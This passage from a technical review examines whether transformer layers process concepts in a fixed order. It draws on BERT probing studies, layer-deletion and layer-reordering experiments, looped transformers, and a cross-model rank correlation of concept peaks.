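Henry's finding that separation peaks are no better than other layers for ablation fits poorly with the common picture of a network as a production line, where early layers handle grammar, later ones meaning, and the last ones the output. The picture combines three separate claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Content | What would refute it |
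|---|---|---|
| Average order | Concepts become readable in a typical order, averaged over many inputs and models | Models agree on the order no more than chance would predict, or the order reverses with the choice of examples |
| Fixed functions | Each range of layers has one job, and each job has one range | Distant ranges do the same job, or one range does several |
| Single pass | The network processes a concept once and then only passes it on | Later layers revise the concept, or rebuild it after a real loss |

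A dip in a depth profile may come from the measurement or the choice of token, so it isn't enough on its own to refute the single-pass claim.

### A grammar-to-meaning order in BERT

Older language software analysed sentences in a fixed sequence, starting with parts of speech and ending with which phrases refer to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, asked whether BERT's layers follow the same sequence. They used eight labelling tasks and the 24-layer version of the model. For each task:

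1. They trained a probe on the embeddings alone (layer 0).
2. They trained a second probe on a weighted average of layers 0 and 1, a third on layers 0 to 2, and so on up to layer 24. Training also set the weights of the average.
3. They computed the gain from each added layer, $\Delta^{(\ell)} = \text{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \text{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)})$, where $P^{(\ell)}$ is the probe that reads layers 0 to $\ell$.
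4. They averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by its gain:

$$\bar E_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

If the scores at layers 0 to 4 of a small model are 80, 86, 90, 90 and 92, the gains are 6, 4, 0 and 2, and the expected layer is 22/12, or about 1.8.

Parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which phrases refer to the same thing). A second measure, based on how much weight a probe with access to all layers gave each layer, showed the same order. The 12-layer version of BERT had the same general order.

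This is good evidence for an average order in BERT, but the method can't detect a concept that fades and returns. The probe for layer 12 also reads layers 0 to 11, so its score may not fall if the concept disappears from layer 12. The average also merges separate peaks. For example, equal gains at layers 4 and 20 give an expected layer of 12, even if layer 12 contributed nothing.

The two measures also put the same tasks at different depths. For many tasks, most of the gain came within the first seven layers, but the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples that a probe can label correctly from shallow cues. Grammatical information was concentrated in a few layers, but information about semantic relations was spread over nearly all of them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that meaning is processed in one range of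 layers.

Tenney and colleagues' own examples count against the claim that the network goes through the stages in a single pass. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. The label changed to an organisation, the sports team, after probes of deeper layers had identified "toronto" as the thing being "smoked", so part of the sentence's meaning was settled before the type of name. The sentences were picked for their ambiguity, so the examples show that revision happens but not how often.

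In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) studied a Dutch BERT model and a multilingual one. They found that even the information for one task, part-of-speech tagging, was spread over different parts of the network, and they suggest combining layers instead of picking the best one.

### How the examples change the order

A task can appear in later layers merely because its examples have long contexts. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) measured the expected layer separately for examples with different context lengths, where context length is the distance between the outermost tokens that a label covers. For several tasks, including coreference and dependencies, the expected layer rose as they included examples with longer contexts.

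The order in which a model seems to resolve names and dependencies can depend on the lengths of the examples. Suppose a model resolves short names at layer 4 on average and long names at layer 7, and short dependencies at layer 3 and long ones at layer 6. Dependencies come first at either length, but in a dataset with only short names and long dependencies, names seem to come first, at layer 4 compared with layer 6. Slobodkin and colleagues found this reversal in BERT. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than names within every range of lengths, but names of 3 to 5 tokens had a lower expected layer than dependencies of 9 or more.

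Varying the mix of lengths for each task could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks, which is about 4% of the 5,040 possible. Some pairs of tasks must therefore keep their order whatever the mix. The finding means that one dataset can't establish a precise sequence, but the average-order claim could still hold in a looser form.

These results show where a probe can read a property, but the removal experiments in *Amnesic Probing* show where BERT's predictions depend on one. When BERT had to fill in hidden words, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although a probe could read that information accurately only towards the last layers. The two separate peaks are evidence against the idea that each job is done in one range of layers, but removal between them may have done less damage because later layers restored the information.

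### Deleting and swapping layers

The best-known proposal of fixed functions for current language models comes from Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They studied five families of open models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and proposed four stages:

| Stage | Proposed job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join neighbouring tokens into words and names | Early attention heads favour nearby tokens |
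| Feature engineering | Build features of meaning | Probes for word sense do best in the middle layers, where the logit lens is still undecided |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear from about the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | Remove unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress tokens become common in the last layers |

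They also intervened on GPT-2 and Pythia models by deleting one layer or swapping two neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. Changes to the first layer were catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in some. Among the middle layers, swapping two did less damage than deleting one.

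These interventions support the idea that the two ends of the network have a special role, but they do little to separate the stages in between. Feature engineering and prediction ensembling both happen in layers that can be deleted or swapped with little damage, so the evidence for a boundary between them comes from probes, the logit lens and counts of neurons. Swapping neighbouring layers is also a weak test of whether order matters, because each layer moves by only one place.

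A further experiment supports the sharpening stage more directly. Lad and colleagues took blocks of five layers and ran each layer twice. In the second half of the network, this made the final predictions more confident, and repeating blocks at 80% to 90% of depth also improved benchmark results. Lad and colleagues present the four stages as a hypothesis about average trends, with approximate boundaries. Several stages may share a layer, and individual tokens may take different paths, so the proposal does not assign a single job to each range of layers.

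### Reversing the middle of a network

A harder test is to rearrange many layers at once. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, did this mainly with Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large. They kept the first and last layers in place, changed a growing number of layers between them, and measured performance on standard benchmarks. They didn't retrain Llama2-7B:

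| Change to the middle layers | Effect on Llama2-7B |
|---|---|
| Skip them | Gradual decline |
| Run them in reverse order | Gradual decline, smaller than with skipping |
| Run them in random order | Gradual decline, smaller than with reverse order |
| Run them side by side on the same input and average the results | Gradual decline, except on mathematical word problems, which suffer badly |
| Replace them with copies of the centre layer | Rapid fall to the level of guessing |

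Reversing the order of the middle layers did less harm than leaving them out, which would be unexpected if each layer needed the finished output of the one before it. The activations of the middle layers also resembled one another and differed from those of the layers at both ends of the network. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a representation space, so one layer can use another's output even in the wrong order.

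They infer from the failure of the copies that the middle layers perform different functions. They may be right, but this comparison is weak evidence. Skipping the same layers also removes their work but does much less damage, so the additional harm must come from running the copies. This may be because a layer applied many times keeps adding similar vectors until they dominate the residual stream. The milder repetition in Lad and colleagues' experiment, which left every other layer in place, did not have this effect.

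Layer order matters for some tasks. Performance on mathematical and abstract reasoning declined most steeply under most of the changes, while performance on commonsense tasks declined less. In a calculation with several steps, one layer may need the previous layer's result. The middle layers therefore seem able to support sequences of steps without requiring every input to go through the same sequence.

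### Models that run the same layers repeatedly

Some newer models reuse layers by design. *Looped Transformers* (2026) defines a looped transformer as one that gets some or all of its depth by applying the same layers several times. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes two versions. Ouro runs its entire stack of layers four times. Huginn runs two layers once, loops a core of four layers, and then runs two more layers once. With 16 passes through the core, Huginn's eight distinct layers perform 68 steps.

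If jobs belong to fixed depths, a loop should spread them over its whole length. If they belong to particular layers, the same jobs should recur on each pass. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, compared these possibilities in four models, using 256 mathematical word problems. At every step they measured how widely attention spreads over earlier tokens:

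$$\text{mixing} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\frac{H(A_i)}{\log i}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $A_i$ is the distribution of token $i$'s attention over itself and the tokens before it, and $H$ is the entropy of that distribution. The score is 0 if each token attends to a single token and 1 if attention spreads evenly.

The pattern of mixing repeated on every pass through the loop, and each layer's score soon became constant. In Ouro, the pattern within one pass resembled the pattern across all the layers of an ordinary Llama model. In a Llama model converted into a looped one, the repeated block went through the middle stages on each pass, while layers outside the loop handled the first and last stages. Huginn also repeated a pattern, but it didn't match that of any ordinary model in the comparison. In these models, particular weights do the same kind of processing each time they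 run.

Mixing describes attention, so its return doesn't show that a concept fades and returns. The activations give a more direct answer. In three of the four models, all except Ouro, the state after each layer converged quickly to a fixed value, with a different value for each layer of the loop. Writing $h_{\ell,r}$ for the state after layer $\ell$ on pass $r$, this means

$$h_{\ell,r+1} \approx h_{\ell,r} \quad \text{for every layer } \ell \text{ in the loop.}$$

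Any score computed from these activations must then repeat too. If newly trained probes for a concept scored 70%, 75%, 80% and 72% at the four layers of a loop, they would score about the same on the next pass, so the profile would fall from 80% to 70% and recover every time. Only a concept that is equally readable at every layer of the loop could avoid this. Measuring how deep these dips are would still require probes for specific concepts on each pass.

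A return of this kind also needn't involve much new computation. Huginn, the converted Llama and the fourth model, Parcae, feed the original input back into the loop at the start of each pass, so details of the input could become readable again because the model has just received them again. Once the cycle is stable, further passes barely change the output.

### Comparing the order of concepts across models

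The average-order claim is also about agreement between models. Henry predicted that concepts would peak in a consistent relative order across architectures, and tested this on seven concepts in 29 base models. For each model, he ranked the concepts by the relative depth of their dominant peak and compared the ranking with the average over models. The rank correlation is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}},$$

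which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Seven concepts form 21 pairs. The result depends heavily on which peak counts as dominant:

| Concepts | Models | Dominant peak | Median $\tau$ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 29 | Highest composite score | 0.05 | 52% |
| 7 | 29 | Tallest separation | 0.43 | 71% |
| 17 | 28 | Tallest separation | 0.404 | 70% |

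With the composite score, 17 models had a positive correlation and 12 had a negative one, which is consistent with chance (p = 0.54). With 17 concepts and the tallest peak, 27 of 28 models had a positive correlation and none had a negative one. An earlier version of the seven-concept test gave a median of 0.473 and a positive correlation in all 26 models, but Henry could not reproduce that result.

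The choice of peak has so much influence because a concept's peaks can lie at opposite ends of the network. In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, credibility peaks at layers 9 and 45, while the dominant peaks of the other six concepts lie between layers 13 and 25. Credibility is therefore the deepest of the seven concepts when layer 45 is treated as its dominant peak, but would be the shallowest with layer 9. Switching between them reverses six of the 21 pairs of concepts and can change $\tau$ by as much as 12/21, or 0.57, which is more than the difference between 0.05 and 0.43. In this model the deep peak has both the higher score and the greater separation, so both rules choose it, but they can disagree elsewhere.

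They disagree because the composite score also increases with width and coherence. Suppose two peaks are equally wide and prominent, with separations of 0.8 at layer 4 and 0.9 at layer 23. If coherence at layer 4 is three times the average and coherence at layer 23 is average, the score's coherence factor is 4 for the early peak and 2 for the late one. The early peak then has the higher composite score, although the concept separates better at the late one.

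The tallest peak is the more natural measure of where concepts are easiest to separate, because coherence can be high for reasons unrelated to the concept. But Henry had already adopted the composite score as the framework's standard, and he reports 0.05 as the main result because he didn't want to switch to the more favourable measure. This is a sound reason not to count the prediction as confirmed, though it doesn't make the composite score a better measure of order.

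The 17-concept result offers some independent support for the higher figure because it uses texts from several language models instead of one. However, it isn't a full replication, since it uses many of the same models and includes the original seven concepts. All three figures may also be slightly too high. If the average ranking includes the model being compared with it, even random rankings would give a $\tau$ of roughly 0.1 for 29 models. The two higher medians are well above that level, while the lowest, 0.05, is below it.

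Even with a correlation of about 0.4, about three in ten pairs of concepts are in the opposite order. The average relative depths of the 17 concepts ranged from 21% for specificity to 81% for exfiltration (the theft of data). Two concepts that far apart probably keep their order in most models. When two concepts have similar average depths, the ranking is little help in predicting their order in a new model.

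### Which claims survive several peaks

The evidence supports the average-order claim as a loose tendency. BERT progresses from grammar to meaning, speech models from sound to meaning, and vision models from simple to complex features. Henry's results based on the tallest peak and the finding that word frequency peaks before valence also support the claim. The tendency is weaker than the word "stages" suggests, since the order can change with the length of the examples or the rule for choosing a peak.

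The claim that layers have fixed functions is best supported for the first and last layers of a network. The first layers convert tokens into a form the later layers can use, and the last layers finalize the output. The layers in between can often be swapped with only a moderate loss in performance, and many do several things at once, so researchers can't infer a middle layer's function from its depth alone.

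The single-pass claim does not hold as a general rule. BERT can revise its label for a name after identifying the name's role in the sentence, and language models that receive images can partly restore the segmentation that the adapter made harder to read. Later layers can also compensate for components that researchers have removed. The claim may still hold for many individual concepts. These may include some with two separation peaks, since the dip between the peaks may come from the measurement.

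Defenders of stages can correctly reply that a concept can reappear in later layers without contradicting an average order. Suppose grammar peaks at 20% and 60% of relative depth, and meaning at 35% and 80%. Grammar comes first by first peak, last peak and average (40% versus 57.5%), yet it becomes easier to read again after meaning has peaked once. If meaning peaked at 10% and 80% instead, meaning would come first by first peak, but grammar would still come first by last peak and average. A study of order should therefore report all the peaks for each concept and check whether the ranking holds under each comparison.
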